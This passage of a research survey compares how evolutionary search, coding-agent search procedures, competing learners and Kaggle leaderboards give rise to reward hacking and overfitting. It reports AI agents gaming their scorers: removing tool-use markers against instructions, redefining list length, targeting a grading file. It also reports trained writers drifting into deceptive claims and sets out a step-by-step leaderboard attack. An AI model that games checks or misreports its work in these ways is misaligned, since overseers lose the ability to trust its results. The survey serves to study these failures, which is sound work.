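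Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not run a policy gradient themselves, so their experiment does not show whether one would have missed the bug. They also used the full game scores, whereas some reinforcement learning experiments clip each reward to a fixed range. Clipping would have weakened the incentive for a policy gradient to exploit a bug worth a million points.

Repeated runs produced variety on some games but not others. The older method's other two runs on Qbert averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, far from the first. On Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs of both methods converged on similar poor solutions. The submarine dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. On the racing game Enduro, most runs learned to accelerate down the middle of the road and bounce off the cars in front. Both strategies are easy to find and score far more than random play, which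 probably makes them hard to leave. Further restarts would probably have found them again.

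## Exploits found by evolving designs and programs

Unlike an evolution strategy, most evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates from one round to the next. They score each candidate with a fitness function, the field's name for a scorer. They then copy the better candidates, alter the copies at random or combine parts of two, and discard the worst. Because the method needs only scores, not a gradient, engineers use it for things like robot bodies and source code.

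Two exploits can coexist in an evolving population, but usually not for long, because the descendants of the higher-scoring one crowd out the other. One output crowds out another in a trained policy in much the same way. Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that even algorithms with extra measures to promote diversity tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

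### Archives that keep more than the winner

Novelty search selects candidates without using the score. The user defines how to measure the difference between two behaviours, and the program keeps the candidates that differ most from earlier ones. It stops when one of them solves the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Kenneth Stanley got the idea. He was breeding pictures on a website when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, though someone who had wanted a car from the start would probably not have selected the alien.

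MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, combines variety with scores:

1. The user chooses features to sort candidates by, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into cells.
2. The program generates random candidates, scores them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and alters a copy of the candidate there.
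4. It scores the altered copy and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

The program then repeats steps 3 and 4. Each candidate competes only with others of its own type, so an exploit can survive even when a different exploit scores higher. Suppose an archive sorts the programs in the toy example by length and running time. Exploit B, the lookup table, is long and fast and is the only program in its cell, so it stays in the archive after the search finds exploit C. A search that kept only its top scorer would drop it. Exploit A is a working program with a few test answers written into it, so it probably falls in the same cell as honest work and replaces it.

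An archive can also keep a low-scoring candidate that is a step toward a high-scoring one. For example, a broken version of exploit C might damage the developer's files but not yet report a perfect result, and so score only 0.3. Ordinary selection would discard it. If it has its own cell in an archive with 100 occupied cells, 1% of later candidates are altered copies of it. If one alteration in 1,000 completes the exploit, the search finds C after about 100,000 further candidates on average, compared with ten million draws from the original model.

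Evolution can reach a useful result through changes that first lower the score. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which self-copying programs evolved the ability to test whether two numbers were equal. In two cases, a mutation along the way halved the program's fitness.

MAP-Elites has produced behaviours that its users thought impossible. One team used it to find a simulated six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Another team disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a small box without grasping it. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper to open and then close around it. Neither result is clearly an exploit, but MAP-Elites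 would keep an exploit in its archive in the same way.

The number of exploits an archive keeps depends on the features its user chose. If those features are length and speed, two exploits that are similar in both share a cell, and the archive discards one. Good features are hard to find for complicated programs. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 evolved versions of the software that surrounds a coding agent. The collection held 112 distinct programs under a strict definition of a duplicate and nine under a loose one. Among the 31 versions with scores, the correlation between how much two programs' code differed and how much their scores differed was only 0.03. Scores are a crude measure of behaviour, since two different exploits can earn the same score, but the result suggests that varied code is not good evidence of varied exploits.

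### Thirty-two anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists about digital evolution to send in results that had surprised them. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and sorted them into four groups. The first group covers fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, and the second covers bugs that the search exposed, including the one in Qbert. The other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble living things.

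In one case from the first group, changing the scorer removed one exploit but allowed another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the search produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the measure to how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures then improved their scores almost tenfold. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

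A second case involved GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. The fitness function compared each version's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many versions had perfect scores although they were still broken. One version had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks to any version when the files were missing, so selection could no longer separate good repairs from bad ones. One candidate's exploit can make the scores useless for a whole population if the candidates share a scorer they can damage. The same could happen in a policy gradient run if the sampled programs shared a file system.

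In the third case, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from copying themselves faster over time. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them, so the test did not detect how fast they copied elsewhere.

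Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs began performing the tasks that sped up copying at random, only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

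Very harmful exploits are rare in the toy example, but another anecdote shows that they need not be. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score for gentle braking. The search found this exploit almost immediately, though such a force would be disastrous on a real ship.

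### What the anecdotes leave out

The collection shows that these exploits are possible, but not how often they occur. Researchers sent in results because they were surprising, and the editors then picked the best. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how frequent exploits are. Lehman and colleagues suggest that rewarding the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but they base this on experience and propose a survey to measure how often surprises happen. They also did not ask for stories about policy gradients, so the collection cannot show that evolution is more prone to exploits than policy gradients are.

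The collection contains one rough comparison between evolutionary search and another kind of optimizer. An algorithm not based on evolution had found two families of lens designs that seemed likely to be the best possible. An evolutionary search then found a design that scored twice as well and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The anecdote doesn't include search budgets, and the collection would probably not have included a case in which both methods found the same sensible lens.

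*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison between an evolutionary algorithm and random search. Each tried 120 extra reward functions for agents that learn to open doors and pick up objects in a grid world, and scored each function by the agents' average success rate during training, over two tasks with three runs each. The best score was 0.71 for the evolutionary search and 0.61 for random search. Metoyer then retested the top three functions from each search with new random seeds. The three from the evolutionary search all scored lower than before, between 0.50 and 0.60, while the three from random search all scored higher, between 0.62 and 0.63.

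The evolutionary search's lead on those tasks therefore seems to have come largely from lucky runs, which makes it another case of the winner's curse rather than an exploit. Metoyer ran each search only once, so the experiment can't establish which method is better. On a third task that neither search had used, the reward function chosen from the evolutionary search did better.

That reward function did not protect against an exploit that was absent during the search. Metoyer added a free action that reset the agent's internal "needs" and rewarded the agent for using it. The agents' average success rate on one task was 0.14 with this action and 0.83 without it. Selection could not favour rewards that withstood the action, because no candidate had faced it.

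### Language models that rewrite programs

Random changes to a program seldom produce an exploit that needs several lines of code to work together. A language model can write all the lines at once, so evolutionary methods that use one to propose changes may easily find exploits that older methods practically could not.

Users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, supply a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function. Language models then propose changes to the program over thousands of rounds of scoring and selection. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the system's developers report on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. The developers interviewed the mathematicians and studied their messages and experiment records.

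They describe reward hacking as a frequent way for experiments to fail. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but another participant, a mathematician, found that it had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluation function that checked the list's length would then get a false value, even though its own code was unchanged. A separate AI agent checked each experiment for known weaknesses before it started. The agent caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the search.

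Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit. A simple count would also mix searches that used different evaluation functions, because participants often stopped an experiment, corrected the function and started again. The study is good evidence that experts regularly encounter exploits in this kind of search, but it did not compare these searches with a trained policy on the same problems.

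The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to the coding agents themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of coding agents and grows a tree of variants, so several lines of development can continue in parallel.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a software tool that it has not used. The scorer checked for special markers that the agent's software recorded whenever it used a tool. The 114th agent scored highly because a change to its code had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the scorer could no longer detect hallucinated tool use. The 96th agent made real progress and scored 1.67, partly because an ancestor had improved the recording of tool use. An archive can keep both agents, but a developer who chose by score alone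 could easily pick the 114th.

While the agents modified themselves, the researchers hid the scorer's code from them. Exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, which agrees with METR's suggestion about o3. Hiding the code did not prevent the exploit with the markers.

### A perfect score on the search tasks

Yu and colleagues searched for better *harnesses* (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model). The agents had to complete code in real software projects so that it worked and resisted a known attack. The search used 30 tasks to score and select harnesses. The researchers held out 30 other tasks with the same types of bug and another 30 with types that were not in the search tasks.

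One variant of the search scored 100% on the 30 search tasks for code that was both working and secure, up from 46.7% for the original harness. This variant let the language model read the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new harness whose rate of working code did not fall. Yu and colleagues examined the code from the winning harness and found that it was not secure. They do not describe how the harness got its score, but it had not edited the grader's files, which they had already put out of reach.

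In a separate test, they removed that protection. The agent immediately targeted the file that calculated the scores, and the reported scores were all 100%. The two perfect scores had different causes, and protecting the files would have prevented only the second.

Yu and colleagues also ran other search methods on the same tasks, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the whole harness at once. These are the gains in security over the original harness, in percentage points and averaged over three runs:

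| Search method | Gain on the search tasks | Gain on unseen types of bug |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, scored on working code only | 3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on both goals | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain vanished because several of its harnesses were written around the specific bugs in the search tasks. One assumed that every bug let a program read beyond the end of its memory while decoding text. Another assumed that the bug was always a write beyond the end, and a third looked for one particular mistake in reserving memory. The search kept these different shortcuts because each was right often enough on the search tasks. They are closer to overfitting than to the deleted answer files, since some of the repairs presumably worked, but they make the harness less useful to a developer working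 on other software.

Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues' own system, kept a little over half of its gain. One of its steps looks for details specific to the search tasks and replaces them with general methods. Yu and colleagues credit this step for the absence of such shortcuts in their own runs. One task is worth 3.3 points, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

### The same coding agents under three search procedures

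SpecBench, the set of 30 programming tasks behind the lookup-table compiler, comes closest to a controlled comparison. The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Codex and Claude Code each used one model, while OpenCode ran with several models from other companies. In about 2,000 runs, they combined these agents with three procedures for deciding which version of the program to work on next:

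- *Tree search* (AIDE) picks the most promising version so far and asks the agent for a new draft, a bug fix or an improvement. The agent sees the steps that led to that version but not the other branches.
- *A single chain* (Linear) always continues from the latest version and returns the last one.
- *A chain that keeps the best* (Autoresearch) also works in sequence but keeps whichever version has passed the most visible tests.

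Keeping the best version can make a brief exploit permanent. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of producing an exploit that outscores all honest work, and the agent abandons it at the next step. After 100 steps, a chain that returns its best version has a 63% chance of returning an exploit, compared with 1% for a chain that returns its last version. The true difference is probably smaller, because real agents build on their earlier code, so an exploit often persists even in a chain that returns its last version.

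In most combinations of agent and procedure, the agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the results differed mainly on the held-out tests. Claude Code's gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three procedures. Codex did best on the held-out tests with tree search and had its largest gap with the chain that kept the best version. OpenCode, by contrast, had its largest gap with tree search and did better on the held-out tests with both chains.

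Codex did best with tree search, so tree search does not seem to cause more reward hacking in general. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exploring branches can uncover either a better design or a fragile program that happens to score well. They conclude that the search procedure matters less than the underlying model's ability. The reversal could also reflect the mix of models behind OpenCode, because its results average over agents of different ability and weaker models had larger gaps.

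The 90th-percentile gap also grew with task size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

A program can pass fewer held-out tests than visible ones even if it was never optimized against the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The median gap for tree search on the same task was 55 points. Some of that larger gap is presumably also due to harder or different held-out tests, and deliberate exploits were rare across the benchmark,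 so the comparison between procedures is mostly about incomplete programs.

When the researchers added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. They think extra tests help when an agent could do the work but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the work itself is too hard.

### Longer searches

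More search did not remove the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search under tree search and the single chain, but stayed flatter for the chain that kept the best version. The worst cases persisted and often got worse. Nearly all agents eventually passed the visible tests, which left little honest progress to reward in later steps.

An earlier study by the same team found a clearer increase. AI agents used tree search to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of each program on its own, and the researchers separately measured whether the program sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. Most of the real improvements seem to have come in the early steps.

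That study also shows why prevalence and severity need separate measurements. On 70.5% of these tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex improved the visible score without a real improvement. This was the lowest rate of the three models tested, but its average gap between visible and real gains was the largest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 84.0%, and the smallest average gap. The gaps varied considerably between runs, so the ranking by severity is less certain than the ranking by prevalence.

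Neither study compares a population with a policy gradient, because no search changed a model's weights. An agent may build on an exploit that is already in the code it is editing, but unlike a policy in training, it becomes no more likely to write the same exploit in a fresh run. Tree search also lacks the variety of a population of different models, because the same agent writes every branch within a run. SpecBench therefore tests how the choice of which program to keep affects the result when the agent's tendencies stay fixed. Earlier reinforcement learning on coding tasks may have produced some of those tendencies, so even the tree searches may be using exploits that a policy gradient had already made common.

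## Learners that are trained against one another

In SpecBench, a program passed or failed its tests regardless of what other agents wrote. When learners compete, as in chess, the reward for a move depends on the opponent, and a trick that wins now may lose once the opponent learns to counter it.

### When the score depends on rivals

Let W_ij be the probability that behaviour i beats behaviour j, counting a tie as half a win. If rivals use behaviour j with probability q_j, the expected reward for behaviour i is

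$$r_i = \sum_j q_j W_{ij}$$

The reward changes whenever the rivals' behavior changes. Suppose an exploit beats unprepared rivals 90% of the time and prepared ones 10% of the time. The exploit wins more often than it loses only while fewer than half of the rivals are prepared.

When a rival counters an exploit, it therefore pushes the learner to search for new ones, just as repairing the scorer does. But Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that a program training against itself can get stuck in a cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors itself, the program's strategy would keep changing but would never cover more than the three moves.

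Contests can also speed up exploits that nobody answers, because only winning counts and not the margin. Suppose the model in the toy example earns 1 when its answer outscores another of its own answers, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Under the replicator equation, the exploits take over at these times:

| | Reward is the proxy score | Reward is winning a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A overtakes honest work | 23 | 9 |
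| Exploit B overtakes A | 92 | 18 |
| Exploit C overtakes B | 138 | 32 |

A higher learning rate could produce the same overall speed, so the more important difference is in the gaps between takeovers. With the ordinary reward, B overtakes A 69 units after A overtakes honest work. In a contest, where B's small lead in score counts as a full win, the gap is only 9 units.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of competing learners finding a flaw in their environment comes from a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but the seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Hiders earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight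 and lost 1 otherwise, seekers earned the opposite, and neither side was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned with PPO, the policy gradient method that Gao and colleagues used, and went through six stages:

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | few |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | about 25 million |
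| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later |

Only surfing relied on a fault in the simulation. An agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter and looked inside. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but surfing appeared about 270 million games later.

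The hiders learned to lock the boxes to prevent surfing, but this only partly worked. Their reward kept falling afterward, probably because one or two hiders often had too little time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that fled the play area behind a shield of boxes, but do not report when this began.

The seekers did see the hiders, so the reward was correct. Surfing is therefore an exploit only if the simulator counts as part of the scorer, as it did in Feldt's aircraft brake experiment.

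Competition probably helped produce the exploit, since surfing is little use until hiders have built shelters and put the ramps out of reach. But Baker and colleagues did not train seekers against a fixed team of hiders that already did both, and such seekers might have learned to surf just as well, or sooner. They did compare hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for exploring, but they measured how far agents and boxes moved, not how many faults the agents found.

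The experiment also doesn't show the effect of many optimizers. In the main runs, all hiders and seekers shared one set of parameters, so a single policy was competing with itself. When each agent had its own parameters, the same six stages appeared but took more training. The sequence was also fairly stable between runs as long as the layout of the space varied. Competition seems to have produced more variety over time than between runs.

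*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of variety in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared memory. A language model evolved each new program against all the earlier ones. Programs from separate runs became robust against opponents in general, and their behaviour converged.

### Copying the strongest learner

Members of a population can also compete for survival without ever playing against one another. *Population based training* works this way. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to adjust settings such as the learning rate while a model trains:

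1. Several models train in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. The program regularly measures how well each model performs.
3. A weak model replaces its weights and settings with those of a stronger one.
4. The program slightly changes the copied settings, and training continues.

At the end, the program returns the model with the highest score. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the method as "inherently greedy".

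Copying one model over another can erase a line of descent. In a population of 20, 19 copies are enough to leave only descendants of one original model, if each copy replaces the last member of a different line. If the program chose the model to copy and the model to replace at random, this would take an average of (20 − 1)², or 361, copies. An exploit found only in a weak model disappears when that model is overwritten, while a high-scoring exploit spreads with the rest of the stronger model's weights. The changed settings restore some variety, but they affect how a model learns more than what it already does.

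As one safeguard, the method lets developers decide which models to copy by using a separate test instead of the score that the gradient raises. That test would then no longer be held out, because the population would adapt to it through copying.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, measured how much copying reduces variety. They had 20 copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different instructions, answer arithmetic problems. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and in one market each token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents didn't know the rules and received no feedback.

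Over 25 rounds, accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10% because short wrong answers paid better than long correct ones. On average, only 1.3 of the 20 original lines survived, compared with 6.7 in a control condition where the researchers replaced agents at random at almost the same rate. Copying alone therefore removed about two-thirds of the lines, and selection removed most of the rest. A second market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy there rose to 94%. Both markets lost variety, but only the one with the faulty payment rule selected for an exploit.

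### Training against many opponents

A population can also make a learner harder to exploit. Czempin and Gleave studied weaknesses in a player's policy rather than in a scorer. They trained players against themselves for 25 million time steps, then froze each one and trained an attacker against it. In Laser Tag, a game where two players try to hit each other with a beam of light, the average attacker was winning after fewer than 15 million steps.

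The researchers then trained new players against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents that were also learning. The opponents differed only in their random seeds, and the method as they describe it has no copying step, despite the paper's title. Attackers generally took longer to beat players that had faced more opponents. They needed almost twice as many steps to beat a player trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained only against itself.

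This protection was incomplete, and training 80 opponents along with the player took 81 times as much computation as ordinary self-play. Attackers trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat players protected this way on average, whereas attackers' results against the self-play group worsened after 20 million steps. Some self-play players were robust without extra opponents.

In a second game, Simple Push, one player must infer a target's location from the other's behaviour. Training against two opponents gave about as much protection as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the useful number of opponents depends on how many weaknesses there are to find, much as the value of extra searchers depends on how many exploits are still undiscovered.

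Two later studies also support training against active rivals. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models became more robust when they trained against attackers that were also learning, rather than against fixed ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an automated negotiator trained without rivals reached far fewer deals once it had to compete with them. A negotiator trained with rivals avoided that drop but still earned poor payoffs, because an input it relied on differed between training and use.

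A developer could apply the same idea to a learned scorer by training it against several optimizers at once. Training against a single policy would mainly expose the exploit that policy had converged on, and different optimizers might expose others. But optimizers that differ only in their random seeds may share many tendencies, as reward models that differ only in their seeds do.

### Competing for an audience

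Competition for people's approval tests more directly whether rivalry encourages harmful exploits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and another language model played 20 audience members who chose between the messages. They trained the writer to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the writer also learned to predict the audience's comments.

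The instructions asked the models to stay faithful to the facts. A separate language model then checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales pitches and for numbers that did not appear in the source material for the other two tasks. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
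|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases. Populist language in election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also increased for both models. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

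El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, at about three extra misleading pitches per 1,000.

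El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models again became more persuasive, but the harmful side effects were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. These answers came from 38 people, but the statistical test treated them as independent, so the result is somewhat less certain than the reported p-value implies.

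### Rivalry or the wish for approval

El and Zou attribute the harmful behaviour to competition, but their model did not train against another learner. The same model wrote both messages and the audience chose one, which is best-of-2 sampling with the audience as the scorer. If the model learned to imitate the winners perfectly, its KL divergence from the starting model would be at most 0.19 nats. El and Zou did not train a version in which the audience rated each message on its own, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from that of seeking approval.

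Training a model to win a judge's approval can produce exploits even without a rival. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics using a language model's verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors.

But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training customer-service agents on rewards that favoured the company did not increase lying beyond random variation. The agents knew that the customer was owed something, such as a refund. They had no rivals, so the result fits El and Zou's explanation, but the tasks and rewards also differed from theirs.

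Studies of untrained agents have the same difficulty. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false claims, though many of those claims may have been honest mistakes. They compared the agents' profits, but not their rates of deception, with those of agents running a business alone. Financial pressure can also increase misalignment without rivals. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), describing a desperate economic situation raised the rate of misaligned choices in single-agent tests by an average of 15 percentage points, and the rate rose in all ten models.

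*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides the closest comparison of persuasion with and without an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to convince a judge of an answer to a question about a short story. The judge could not read the story. In debates, two copies of the model defended different answers and could respond to each other's arguments. In the other condition, one model argued alone, and its assigned answer was wrong half the time.

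Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, but training a model to argue alone produced no such improvement. Showing the judge two of the lone arguments side by side closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single argument, but the judge still did not become more accurate as the models became more persuasive. The models in this test had trained alone, so the test does not show what training on side-by-side comparisons would do.

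Competition may have helped here because debaters can reply to each other. A debater can win by exposing a false claim, so an attempt to fool the judge gives the opponent something to attack. El and Zou's writers could not reply to each other, and neither can websites that compete for search rankings. Both can win only by making their own message more appealing to the scorer.

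## Kaggle and AI leaderboards: thousands of entries against one test score

On Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine learning competitions, teams try to predict missing information, such as what a photograph shows, and the best score wins. Teams can't reply to one another's entries. A popular contest attracts more than a thousand teams and tens of thousands of entries, all scored on the same test examples.

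### Public and private scores

Kaggle gives contestants the test examples without the answers, and they submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle secretly divides the examples into a public and a private part. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows how each team did on the public part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) notes that it lists only each team's best public score across all its submissions. When the contest ends, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which determine the winner.

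The public score is therefore the proxy score, and the private part is a held-out test, like the one in SpecBench. Contestants have overfitted if their entries do better on the public part than on the private part because the entries match accidental features of the public part. Overfitting is *adaptive* when it comes from using earlier scores to design later entries.

### Entries fixed in advance

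Suppose contestants prepare k entries before anyone sees a score, and the public part has n examples. For an entry with true accuracy a and public accuracy â, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat a - a| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The chance that at least one of the k entries is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that limit equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

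$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 4,000 public examples and δ = 5%, the largest error is at most 2.1 percentage points for one entry, 3.6 for 700 and 4.6 for 700,000. Because the number of entries, k, appears only inside a logarithm, even a very large number of entries adds little room for luck as long as nobody uses the scores. The expected maximum of many draws grows slowly for the same reason.

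### A high score without a model

This limit no longer holds once contestants learn from their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without a model or any training data. For a contest with yes-or-no answers, it has four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Look at their public scores, which will all be close to 50%.
3. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%.
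4. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

A slightly stronger version also uses the lists that scored below 50%. It reverses all their answers, which turns a score of 49% into 51%.

With 4,000 public examples, random scores have a standard deviation of 0.79 points. After the reversals, the lists therefore score 50.63% on average. This advantage is tiny for one list, but the vote combines all of them. With 700 lists, the correct answer to a public example leads by an average of 8.8 votes, and the lead has a standard deviation of about 26.5. The majority is right with probability

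$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.334) \approx 63\%$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As long as k is much smaller than n, the gain over 50% is about √(k/n)/π. Blum and Hardt's own version, which discards about half of the lists, would reach about 59%.

The private score stays at 50% because the public scores contain no information about the private answers. These are the average results for the stronger version, with 4,000 public examples:

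| Random lists | Best single list, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 700 | 52.5% | 63.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

If 700 people each guessed once without sharing their scores, the best of them would reach about 52.5%. One person with 700 submissions could reach 63%, and so could the 700 people if they shared their scores. For this kind of exploit, the number of contestants matters much less than whether anyone combines the scores. A policy gradient also combines scores, since each update builds on the previous ones. A single policy trained on a fixed set of test examples could therefore overfit them more than many contestants working separately would.

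Kaggle slows the attack by limiting how often teams can submit. It also rounds the scores, but only to about five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this example.

### How the Ladder limits the attack

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

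Most of the random lists then produce no information. Of 700, only about seven on average beat every earlier one, and the required margin lowers that number further. A vote among so few lists improves the score very little. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, even an attack adapted to the Ladder distorted the score no more than chance would be expected to across that many random lists.

They also prove a limit for every possible strategy. The error of the best score on the leaderboard grows at most in proportion to

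$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

No leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n). For small contests, the Ladder's guarantee is weak. With 4,000 examples and 700 submissions, its full formula limits the error to about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the attack gains 13 points on an ordinary leaderboard. With 700,000 submissions, the limit rises to only about 26 points, while the attack would push an ordinary leaderboard's public score close to 100%.

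A population can weaken this protection because the simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each team. People with several accounts, or teams that share their scores, can therefore learn more about the test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record per leaderboard rank instead. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a separate weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

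### Little overfitting in 120 contests

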